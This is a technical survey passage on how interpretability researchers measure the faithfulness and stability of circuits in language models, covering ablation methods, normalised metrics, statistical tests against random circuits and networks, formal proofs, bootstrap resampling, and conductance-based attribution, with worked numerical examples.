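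Miller and colleagues showed that the correct circuit can depend on the ablation method, even in tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where the right circuit should be clear. In one of these transformers, an edge carries only each token's position to an attention head. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit needs the edge. A corrupted prompt has the same positions, so patching from it changes nothing and the edge looks unnecessary. Earlier work had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the truth and used it to judge discovery methods that patched from corrupted prompts. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three discovery methods they tried recovered the circuit perfectly.

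So a faithfulness of 87% describes a circuit together with a test. Comparing it with another paper's 80% means little unless the tests match.

### Keeping edges or keeping components

Ablating edges can differ enough from ablating whole components that the two tests need separate names. Bayat Makou and colleagues call a test edge-level evaluation if only the selected edges carry clean activations. Source-level evaluation is a shortcut that keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected outgoing edge.

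Suppose component A influences the output by three routes, which add up to the model's full effect. The direct route contributes 0.5, the route through B contributes 0.3 and the route through C contributes 0.2. A discovery method selects the edges A→B and B→output. Edge-level evaluation gives this circuit a faithfulness of 0.3. Source-level evaluation also opens A's direct edge to the output, which raises the score to 0.8. (The edge from A to C opens too, but C's own output stays corrupted because C sends out no selected edge.)

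The higher score is for a larger circuit than the one discovered. The discovered circuit contains two of the five edges, but source-level evaluation lets clean activations through four. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* counts a node as all its outgoing edges, so under its rule this would be a circuit of four edges with a faithfulness of 0.8. Reporting two edges and 0.8 combines the smaller circuit's size with the larger circuit's score. The mismatch can be far greater in a real model, where one head can have hundreds of outgoing edges.

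Source-level evaluation always lets more clean information through than edge-level evaluation, but it doesn't always give a higher score. On IOI, Miller and colleagues got higher scores from edges than from whole heads, probably because some of the extra edges left clean in whole-head evaluation carry signals against the right answer, so corrupting them increases the logit difference. They advise testing a circuit at the same level of detail the researcher used to specify it, including any token positions.

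### Dividing by a small effect

Normalisation makes scores comparable between tasks, but the scores become misleading when the full model barely responds to the change of prompt. Suppose the probability difference rises by 0.01 in the full model and by 0.21 in the circuit. Faithfulness is then 21, although the two changes differ by only 0.20. On another prompt, the logit difference changes by 2.00 in the full model and by 1.80 in the circuit. The gap is again 0.20, now in logits, but faithfulness is a good 0.90.

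Real prompts produce such cases. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. They used multiple-choice questions about marketing and measured the probability of the correct option minus the average of the three wrong ones. (The first authors of this paper and of *Demystifying Variance* are two different people named Wu.)

| Question | Model, clean | Model, corrupted | Circuit | Reported faithfulness | Gap between circuit and model |
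|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 1.09 |

On question 1 the model's change is only 0.12, and dividing by it turns a moderate gap into a faithfulness of 2.15. On question 2 the model does better on the corrupted prompt than on the clean one, so the denominator is negative. On question 3 the circuit itself is wrong. The model gives the correct option nearly all the probability, while the circuit scores the other options slightly higher.

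Wu and Barez propose a bounded alternative called normalised deviation faithfulness, or NDF:

NDF = 1 − min( |m(model, clean) − m(circuit, clean)| / |m(model, clean) − m(model, corrupted)|, 1 )

The NDF treats overshooting and undershooting alike and always lies between 0 and 1, so no single prompt can dominate an average. But it still divides by the model's effect, so when that effect is small, a near miss can get the same score as a real failure. Questions 1 and 3 both get an NDF of 0, although one circuit is off by 0.14 and the other by 1.09.

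Averaging over a dataset doesn't always prevent extreme scores either. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit over a whole set of ambiguous sentences. Faithfulness approached 1 slowly and unevenly as the circuits grew to include more features.

### One prompt as the circuit grows

Wu and colleagues studied this variation on single prompts in detail. They express the score as unfaithfulness, which is the distance of faithfulness from its ideal value:

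U = |1 − faithfulness|

Their main example uses GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement. A plural noun calls for a plural verb, and the corrupted prompt makes the noun singular. They searched for a circuit on each prompt separately, so no other prompt could influence the result. With circuits of about 826 edges, most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one had about 20. For that prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 edges and rose to around 80 as the circuit grew.

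A larger circuit can be further from the model than a smaller one. For example, suppose the model's total effect is 0.01, the sum of five contributions that largely cancel, and we add them in order of size.

| Contributions included | Latest contribution | Running total | U | Pessimistic U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.40 | 0.40 | 39 | 39 |
| 2 | −0.39 | 0.01 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | +0.30 | 0.31 | 30 | 30 |
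| 4 | −0.25 | 0.06 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

With two contributions, the circuit matches the model exactly, but only because the three it omits happen to cancel. Wu and colleagues explain non-monotonic scores similarly. A single prompt compares the circuit and the model on only one input, where even quite different functions can give the same output.

Their remedy is the pessimistic unfaithfulness in the last column, which takes the worst value at the current circuit size or any larger one:

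pessimistic U(m) = max of U(n) over all tested sizes n ≥ m

This gives a circuit no credit for matching the model by chance. But its score now depends on which sizes the researcher tested and on the larger circuits that the same method found, so it describes the whole search and not just that circuit.

### Is the variation benign?

Wu and colleagues conclude that variation between prompts is largely benign. Prompts with extreme unfaithfulness scores were usually those where the full model's effect was close to zero. The raw difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. On this account, the extreme scores come from dividing by a near-zero effect and do not show that the circuit has failed.

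The first of these correlations is weak evidence. Unfaithfulness is the gap divided by the effect, so it would tend to be high for small effects even if the gaps were random. The correlation with the plain gap is better evidence because it doesn't follow from how the gap is defined. It generally held across three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, with exceptions. Many of the correlations were not statistically significant, and one template that showed the opposite trend had only 11 prompts. On Greater-Than, the gap first rose with the effect and then fell. For this check, Wu and colleagues dropped the prompts in the top 30% of each template's range of effects. They argue that this does no harm because their claim concerns small effects. That is fair, but the reported correlations are cleaner than the full data would give.

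Their explanation of the pattern also makes the conclusion less reassuring. A few important edges contribute much more on prompts with a strong effect than on prompts with a weak one, while the many minor edges contribute about the same on both. Wu and colleagues call this selective contribution scaling. Suppose the important edges contribute 0.90 on a strong prompt and 0.10 on a weak one, and the minor edges contribute 0.05 on both. A circuit of the important edges then captures 95% of the total on the strong prompt but only 67% on the weak one. The omitted edges contribute the same amount on both prompts, but that amount is a larger share of what the model does on the weak prompt.

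A small gap can also matter when the model is nearly undecided. On question 1 above, the probability difference is −0.04 for the model and 0.10 for the circuit, so on average the model prefers the wrong options and the circuit prefers the right one. This circuit therefore doesn't help explain the model's mistake. Question 3 has an extreme score even though its denominator, the model's effect, was 0.43, which isn't tiny. That circuit came from a different method, model and kind of task, so it doesn't contradict the results of Wu and colleagues, but it limits how far one can extend them.

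They also report a real failure. They took the circuit for one agreement prompt and applied it to a second prompt with a different sentence pattern, which tends to use different edges. On the second prompt, the full model's probability difference was 0.120 in favour of the plural verb, and that prompt's own circuit gave 0.072. The first prompt's circuit gave −0.224, so it favoured the singular.

The IOI results of Miller and colleagues support the same conclusion. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which small denominators easily explain. But the scores of the middle half of the prompts also spanned up to 50 percentage points. GPT-2 small prefers the right name on over 99% of IOI sentences, usually by a wide margin, so small denominators probably cannot explain that spread.

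The label "benign" therefore seems right for the most extreme scores on simple templated tasks, but too generous as a general rule. A researcher can tell benign scores from the others by listing the model's effect and the plain gap next to each ratio, and by counting the prompts on which the circuit reverses the model's preference.

### Averaging over prompts

A circuit's score on a dataset can be the average of the per-prompt ratios or the ratio of the averages. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages for IOI, and Miller and colleagues found that averaging the ratios instead gave substantially higher percentages for the same circuit. Three invented prompts show how much the two scores can differ.

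| Prompt | Model's change | Circuit's change | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 21.00 |

The average of the ratios is 7.6, almost entirely because of prompt 3. The ratio of the averages is 2.91 / 3.01, or 0.97.

Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of averages for two reasons. Discovery methods average edge scores over prompts before selecting edges, so this score matches what those methods try to recover. The score also gives little weight to prompts on which the model barely responds.

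However, the ratio of averages lets errors in opposite directions cancel. If the model's change is 2.0 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's is 3.5 on one and 0.5 on the other, the ratio is a perfect 1.0 even though the circuit is off by 1.5 on both. The 0.97 in the table above is also partly due to the overshoot on prompt 3 offsetting shortfalls on the other two.

We can avoid both problems by summing the absolute values of the gaps and dividing by the sum of the model's changes. The unfaithfulness is then 0.50 / 3.01 = 0.17 for the three prompts in the table and 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75 for the two prompts with opposite errors.

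## Testing a given circuit against chance

A circuit's score is hard to judge without knowing what other subgraphs of the same model would score. If most random subgraphs of the same size recovered 80% of the logit difference, a circuit that recovered 87% would be unremarkable. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned this comparison into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits.

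### Three ideal properties and five tests

In their account, an ideal circuit has three properties. Mechanism preservation means the circuit performs the task as well as the full model. Mechanism localisation means removing the circuit destroys the model's ability to perform the task. Minimality means the circuit has no redundant edges.

Each test produces a p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Shi and colleagues reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

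| Property | Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic | A good circuit should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation | Equivalence | Circuit and model outperform each other about equally often | Share of prompts on which the circuit scores higher | Not reject |
| Localisation | Independence | With the circuit ablated, the model's scores are unrelated to its normal scores | Dependence between the two sets of scores | Not reject |
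| Minimality | Minimality | Removing a given edge matters more than removing a useless one, over 90% of the time | Share of useless edges that it beats | Not reject, for any edge |
| Preservation | Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | Share of random circuits that it beats | Reject |
| Localisation | Partial necessity | Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random one at most 90% of the time | Share of random circuits that it beats | Reject |

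In the tests for equivalence, independence and minimality, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal. A circuit therefore passes unless the data contradict that hypothesis, and passing is easier with a small dataset. To pass the tests for sufficiency and partial necessity, a circuit must beat random circuits.

The equivalence test allows a margin of 0.1, so the circuit should outscore the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The test does not account for the size of the differences, so a circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores far above it on half the prompts and far below it on the other half passes.

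To test for independence, Shi and colleagues use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which also detects non-linear relationships. They shuffle the full model's scores among the prompts many times and recompute the HSIC each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a higher value than the true pairing. Some dependence may have a trivial cause, such as one name being more probable than another in any context, which would shift both scores.

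The minimality test measures the effect of each edge e on the circuit C:

δ(e, C) = E | s(C) − s(C without e) |

Here s is the task score. To find out what values δ takes for a useless edge, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and remove one of the new edges. They repeat this thousands of times and compare the δ of each real edge with the resulting values, using a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of edges tested.

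Because the test removes one edge at a time, it can miss edges that are redundant only as a group. In an example from *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026), three nodes compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the output is their exclusive-or, which equals x₂ because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any one node changes the output, but removing both copies of x₁ does not.

### Results for the six circuits

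Two of the circuits are hard-coded in transformers compiled from known programs. One program reverses a sequence and the other computes the proportion of x's in it. Another two are the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small. The last two are in toy transformers without MLP blocks. They are the induction circuit, which repeats a continuation that appeared earlier in the text, and the Docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a Python docstring.

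| Circuit | Prompts on which it outscores the model | Equivalence | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded, both | Scores identical | Pass | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-Than | 7% | Fail | Fail (below 0.001) | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail (0.01) | Disputed |

The hard-coded circuits behave as they should, although they pass equivalence by design. The equivalence test doesn't work on them because they always tie with the model and so never outscore it. The paper contradicts itself on the Docstring circuit. The main text says the circuit is minimal, but the appendix says that only the induction and hard-coded circuits are, and that fewer than half of Docstring's edges stand out from the useless ones.

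The induction circuit passed the independence test, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The dataset has only 40 text sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test misses a real dependence.

The failures on minimality are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues removed edges from the published circuits, starting with those that mattered least. They could remove about half the edges in the Greater-Than circuit without making it less faithful, and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit with little effect.

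### Beating random circuits

For the sufficiency test, Shi and colleagues build random circuits by adding random walks from the model's input to its output until the circuit reaches a chosen size. Every edge therefore lies on a path from input to output, whereas most edges drawn one by one would not. They draw 100 random circuits of each size, and a circuit must outperform at least 96 of them to pass.

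The Docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the model's edges, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits beat random circuits with 90%. The 90% result is less impressive than it sounds. If edges were drawn independently, a random circuit with 90% of them would contain every edge of a given 50-edge circuit only 0.5% of the time (0.9^50), so even random circuits this large nearly always lack part of the mechanism.

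In the partial necessity test, ablating any of the four discovered circuits did significantly more damage than ablating random circuits of equal size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could include edges from the circuit being tested, the Docstring circuit no longer passed. For IOI and Greater-Than, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit. This happened with corrupted prompts but not with zero ablation, and it resembles what Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found when they ablated all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Shi and colleagues conclude that ablation damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

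### A worked example

Suppose a circuit is more faithful than 970 of 1,000 random circuits of the same size, and the other 30 do at least as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false findings in the field, gives the usual formula for the p-value:

p = (1 + random circuits that do at least as well) / (1 + all random circuits) = 31 / 1,001 = 0.031

A randomly drawn circuit would rank this high about 3% of the time. This is below the 5% significance level, so we can reject the hypothesis that the circuit is a typical random circuit.

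The sufficiency test gives a very different p-value for the same count because it tests whether the circuit beats at least 90% of all random circuits. The circuit beat 970 random circuits when 900 would be expected at that threshold, which gives a p-value below one in a trillion. Raising the threshold to 97% gives a p-value of about 0.55. Drawing more random circuits would shrink the first p-value further, even if the circuit still beat 97% of them. A paper that reports a tiny p-value should therefore state the test and the threshold.

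Neither p-value says that the circuit is faithful. It could recover 12% of the model's behaviour while random circuits typically recover 2%. Nor is there a 97% chance that the circuit is correct. GPT-2 small has more than 10^1,900 possible subgraphs of 1,000 edges, and 3% of that is still an astronomical number of rivals. (Whether several of them could explain the behaviour equally well is the question of non-identifiability.)

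Selection is a bigger problem, because the researcher searched for a faithful circuit but is comparing it with circuits drawn at random. If someone drew 1,000 random circuits and tested the best one against another 1,000, they would expect only about one of the new circuits to match it. That gives a p-value of about 0.002 without any insight into the model. Scoring on new prompts removes the part of this advantage that comes from luck with the old prompts, but not the rest of the advantage from the search. Trying several candidates or metrics and reporting only the best makes the problem worse.

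### Choosing stronger controls

Random circuits of equal size are the easiest opponents. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, include this comparison in a software library for circuit analysis, and report how far the circuit lies from the random average:

z = (circuit's score − mean random score) / standard deviation of random scores

If random circuits average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a circuit that scores 0.60 has a z-score of 10. The random scores may be far from normally distributed, so it is safer to compute the p-value from the circuit's rank among the random circuits than from its z-score. The library also compares the circuit with an equal-sized set of the components with the largest weights.

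A stricter control would match influence as well as size. Some heads affect the output on almost any text, so a search may pick them up whatever the task. A researcher could measure how much ablating each edge changes the output on ordinary text, group the edges into bands by the size of that change, and build random circuits with the same number of edges from each band as the real one. If the real circuit beat these, that would be evidence that it matters for this task specifically. Matching on the task's own edge scores wouldn't work for a method like EAP, which leaves no equally high-scoring edges outside the circuit. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Seth and colleagues match on influence, though large weights may be a rough stand-in for influence.

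### Networks with nothing to find

Another control runs the same search on a network with random weights. If it finds an equally convincing circuit there, the circuit found in the trained model is weak evidence of what that model learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis produces an explanation of a system that contains no relevant mechanism.

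Its own experiments use probes, which are simple models trained to predict some property from a network's activations. On film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT, an earlier language model, predicted the reviewer's sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the individual words and survives a pass through random layers.

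A test on Pythia-160M, in which probes predicted places' coordinates from their names, was more favourable to the trained model. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones.

For evidence on circuits, the paper relies on earlier exhaustive searches of toy models, which found many incompatible explanations for one behaviour, including in random networks. It describes Shi and colleagues' work as the closest existing version of the test it recommends, and extends the idea from random circuits to random networks. The test runs the whole discovery method on each randomised network, scores what it finds, and puts the results in the formula above. Twenty networks are enough for a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048, if the real finding scores better than all of theirs.

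This test needs care on IOI. A network with random weights would barely favour Mary over John, so calculating normalised faithfulness would mean dividing by a number close to zero. KL divergence would also be misleading, because the network's output barely changes between prompts and even an empty circuit would look faithful. Milder controls may be more informative. *The Dead Salmons* suggests randomising a single block, using a partly trained version of the model, or shuffling the correct answers. Each control tests a different claim, so researchers should report which one they used.

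### Proving that a fixed circuit stays faithful

All of these tests sample prompts, and a circuit can match the model on every sampled input and diverge on one nearby. Hadad and colleagues replace the sampling with a proof. For a circuit C in a network G, they certify that

‖ C(z) − G(z) ‖ ≤ δ for every input z within distance ε of the chosen examples

The components outside the circuit stay fixed at a constant such as zero. To obtain the proof, Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed both the same input. They then give the combined network to a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs. If the bounds place the two outputs within δ of each other, the circuit and the full network agree to that tolerance on every input in the region. A second version covers ablation by certifying that the circuit stays close to the model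 for every set of values the outside components could take on inputs in a given region.

The comparison is between two versions of a search that removes components one by one. One checks sampled inputs before each removal, and the other requires a proof.

| Images | Components kept, sampling | Components kept, proof | Sampled circuits that were robust | Time, sampling | Time, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
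| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The circuits with proofs were all robust because the search rejects any removal it can't certify. The failure rate of the sampled circuits is more informative, given that one to three extra components were enough on average to guarantee robustness.

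The guarantee covers only the chosen regions and tolerance, and it treats the circuit as fixed. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) instead offers guarantees about changes to the dataset used to discover the circuit. Hadad and colleagues tested only small vision models, with neurons or convolutional filters as the components, and they acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models. Faster verifiers would still leave a difficulty with language, because a slightly shifted word embedding usually corresponds to no word, whereas a slightly brighter traffic sign is still a possible image. A proof about small shifts would therefore not cover replacing "Mary" with "Sally".

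## Rediscovering the circuit on new data and settings

Every test so far takes the circuit as given. To find out whether a second search would return the same edges, a researcher has to run the search many times and compare the results.

### The bootstrap

Ideally the researcher would collect many new datasets and search each one. The bootstrap imitates this with a single dataset. For a circuit found on 1,000 prompt pairs, the steps are:

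1. Draw 1,000 pairs from the dataset at random, with replacement, so that some pairs appear several times and others not at all. Keep each clean prompt together with its corrupted one.
2. Rerun the whole pipeline on this resample, including any choice that depends on the data, such as the cut-off.
3. Save the circuit's edges and its circuit error or faithfulness.
4. Repeat this, say, 100 times.
5. Compute the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits (4,950 pairs for 100 circuits) and look at the spread as well as the mean.

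Repeating the search with EAP or EAP-IG takes little more compute than running it once. An edge's score on one prompt pair doesn't depend on the other pairs, so you can compute all the scores once and repeat only the averaging and selection. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 pairs, this requires storing about 32 million scores. ACDC needs a full rerun each time because its tests depend on one another.

A bootstrap resample contains about 63% of the original pairs. Average scores vary across resamples about as much as they would across fresh datasets of the same size, which is why the bootstrap works. But resamples contain no new sentences, so if all 1,000 sentences follow one template, the bootstrap gives no information about other templates. The researcher then also needs new datasets or paraphrased prompts.

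### Reading a Jaccard index

A Jaccard index is lower than the share of edges that two circuits have in common. If the circuits are of equal size, that share is

shared = 2J / (1 + J)

If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 72, they contain 128 distinct edges in total, so their Jaccard index is 72/128, or 0.56. They would need to share 89 edges to reach an index of 0.8.

Some overlap comes from chance. If two random circuits each contain a fraction p of the model's edges, then about p² of the edges are in both and 2p − p² are in at least one, so they score about

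J(chance) = p / (2 − p)

Two random circuits that each contain 1% of the edges have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.005. The expected index rises to about 0.11 for circuits with 20% of the edges and 0.82 for circuits with 90%, so an index of 0.8 between circuits that large is no evidence of stability.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026), a paper on training a model to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, divides each overlap index by its chance value. Across random seeds, its IOI circuits had a median index of 0.53, or 205 times chance, and its subject–verb agreement circuits had 0.68, or 59 times chance. IOI has the higher multiple despite its lower index because its chance overlap was lower. These multiples help to rule out chance, but they are a poor measure of how stable a small circuit is. In GPT-2 small, two seven-edge circuits that share one edge have an index of only 0.08, which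 is still about 700 times chance.

The same paper reports containment, the share of the smaller circuit's edges that are also in the larger one. For IOI this was 0.93, so the seeds had mostly produced smaller and larger versions of one circuit, which the index of 0.53 alone would not show.

Random edges are also a weak baseline, since searches on quite different tasks tend to select some of the same highly active components. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) has better reference points. It studies the circuits that language models use when they rate text, and compares the overlap between circuits found under reworded instructions with three other overlaps.

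| Comparison | Jaccard index of edges |
|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.007–0.05 |
| Circuits for different but related rating tasks | 0.24–0.49 |
| Circuits from two halves of the same data | 0.65–0.80 |
| Original and reworded instruction, in one example | 0.75 |

In one example, Qwen2.5-7B judges whether one sentence follows from another. The circuits found on the two halves of the data overlapped by 0.65 to 0.70, so rewording the instruction, which changed a quarter of the circuit, had no more effect than resampling. Without the split-half figure, a reader might have attributed that change to the wording.

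Bayat Makou and colleagues needed the same kind of baseline for their circuits from prompts with rarer and more common words, because the indices alone, which ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, could make word frequency seem to matter more than it did. Two circuits from the same frequency band shared only 8 to 55 more edges than two from different bands, out of 400 to 3,600 edges per circuit. The difference was statistically clear in all five models, but most of the disagreement between circuits occurred even when word frequency stayed the same.

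### Why averaging leaves the ranking unsettled

Circuits change between resamples because edge scores differ from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-2 small by patching edges exactly, one prompt pair at a time. A typical edge's effect had a standard deviation of about half its mean. EAP's approximations of the same effects were smaller on average, but their standard deviation was larger than their mean, so EAP adds relative noise to effects that already vary.

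Averaging over prompts reduces the noise, but slowly. With 100 prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean leaves a standard error of

0.5 / √100 = 0.05, or 5% of the mean

That is precise enough for an edge that scores twice the cut-off. It is not enough near the cut-off, where many edges have similar scores. Take two edges whose true means are 0.101 and 0.099, with a cut-off of 0.100 between them. The gap is 2%, and each mean has a standard error of 5%. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the two edges come out in the wrong order 39% of the time. Making the gap twice its standard error would take 5,000 prompts, or 20,000 if the standard deviation equals the mean, as it roughly does with EAP. (Fewer would do if the two effects rise and fall together.)

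How much this affects the whole circuit depends on how many edges lie near the cut-off. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of vision transformers, checks this by running 20 searches for each class of image at sample sizes from 8 to 128 and plotting the mean Jaccard index against sample size. If the curve is still rising at the largest sample the researcher can run, more data will help. If it has flattened well below 1, it is probably better to report a core of stable edges and leave the rest undecided.

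### Resampled, new and paraphrased prompts

Méloux and colleagues ran the fullest test of this kind. They used EAP-IG to search for circuits on three tasks (IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement) in three models (GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version). They repeated each search on 100 bootstrap resamples, on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard index for the eight combinations they report, with the circuit error in the last two columns.

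| Task and model | Bootstrap | New dataset | Paraphrase | Error, bootstrap | Error, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
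| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Mean | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

By the formula above, two bootstrap circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges, and two circuits from new datasets about 88%. The three means cover different combinations because nobody paraphrased the agreement prompts. Over the five combinations with all three tests, the means are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. The 1.00 for agreement in GPT-2 small is uninformative because that circuit has only one edge.

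The low bootstrap figure is odd because resampling one dataset should change the average scores about as much as generating a new one of the same size, so the two columns should be similar. Méloux and colleagues read the gap as a sign that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the sample, and also report that the bootstrap circuits were less faithful, but the errors suggest another explanation. On IOI in Llama, the circuit from the original dataset had an error of 0.65 before any resampling, almost the same as the bootstrap circuits, compared with 0.15 for the new datasets. The original IOI prompts came from Hanna and colleagues and the new ones from the generator of Wang and colleagues, so the two tests probably differ in their prompts or sample sizes as well as in how they resample. The bootstrap column still shows that those searches were unstable, but the comparison between columns is less informative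 than it seems.

Several of these circuits also had errors of 0.66 to 0.80, which few researchers would consider good enough to publish. Much of the instability in the Llama results comes from searches that had not found a working circuit. GPT-2 small on IOI is a fairer test, with an error of 0.11 and a bootstrap index of 0.67, which corresponds to about 80% shared edges.

The mean index can also hide variation between pairs. In GPT-2 small, the pairwise indices clustered around several values, so the search seems to return one of a few distinct circuits. If half of 100 searches returned one circuit and the other half returned another with no edges in common, the mean index would be about 0.5, even though every pair would score 0 or 1.

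Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the bar for a stable circuit. Only the single-edge circuit reaches it on the bootstrap, while three others do on new datasets. The bar is stricter for small circuits, because two circuits of seven edges that share six score only 0.75. Whether a circuit needs to reach the bar also depends on its use. *CircuitSteer* (2026) averages over the features in a circuit to build steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Resampling its examples for Gemma-2-2B gave edge indices of only 0.58 and 0.77 on two tasks, but the steering vectors had cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.90.

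### Changing the settings

Another laboratory might use the same prompts but a different variant of the method. Méloux and colleagues tested seven configurations on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They changed the scoring rule, took the median of the scores instead of the sum, or replaced the corrupted activations with averages. They compared each circuit with the median circuit of the seven.

On IOI the index fell as low as 0.071. The two circuits had six and nine edges, which fits a single shared edge (1/14). On Greater-Than the lowest value was 0.086, and on agreement it was 0.531. Circuit error was no help in choosing between the configurations. Five of the seven IOI circuits had an error of 0.69, including the two that shared almost nothing. (That error is high, so this doesn't show that two good explanations disagree.)

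Even lower values can be misleading. In the base Llama model, one configuration returned 448 edges on IOI, while the median circuit had seven, and the index between them was 0.016. Since 7/448 is 0.016, the large circuit must contain all seven edges of the small one. The two configurations differ in how many edges they include, but they may well share the most important ones.

The selection rule probably adds to the instability. It starts with the 30 edges that have the largest absolute scores and adds more until some path connects the input to the output. It also prunes edges with no path to the output, which is why many of the final circuits have fewer than 30 edges. A tiny change in score can push one edge near the output below the cut-off, and the rule then also removes every edge that reached the output only through it.

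Circuits also depend on how strongly the researcher perturbs the model. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues replaced the corrupted prompts with fixed-direction noise in the token embeddings, at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. As the noise grew, the circuits generally became less faithful and less alike. The critical region was near 0.2, where both measures varied most relative to their means while the average error was still fairly low. They recommend this amplitude as a starting point for a stress test of GPT-2 small, but other models' embeddings may be on a different scale.

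Above 0.5, the circuits became more stable again but performed badly. A search that returned the same useless edges every time would have a Jaccard index of 1, so stability should be reported together with faithfulness.

### Conductance instead of integrated gradients

Part of the instability comes from the estimate of each edge's effect, and a better estimate might reduce it. Wu and colleagues propose conductance-based EAP, or CEAP, which changes one factor in EAP-IG. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt x₀ to the clean prompt x₁ in a straight line, with α running from 0 to 1, and look at how an activation a and the output metric M change on the way:

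integrated gradients = (a(x₁) − a(x₀)) · ∫ (∂M/∂a) dα

conductance = ∫ (∂M/∂a) · (da/dα) dα

In practice both are sums over K steps. If gₖ is the gradient at step k and aₖ the activation there, then

EAP-IG score = Σ gₖ · (a_K − a₀) / K

CEAP score = Σ gₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

An edge carries many such numbers, and its score is the sum over them. EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, as if the activation moved at a constant speed. CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation actually moved during that step. The difference matters when an activation moves a long way while the output ignores it, as in this simplified version of a counterexample from the paper:

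| | Edge 1: activation moves by | Edge 1: gradient | Edge 2: activation moves by | Edge 2: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Edge 1 changes the output by 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and edge 2 changes it by 3. CEAP gives exactly these scores. EAP-IG multiplies edge 1's total movement of 5 by its average gradient of 2/3 and gets 3.33, so it ranks edge 1 above edge 2. Wu and colleagues prove that when the edges' effects are additive, conductance always ranks the edges by their patching effects, while integrated gradients may not.

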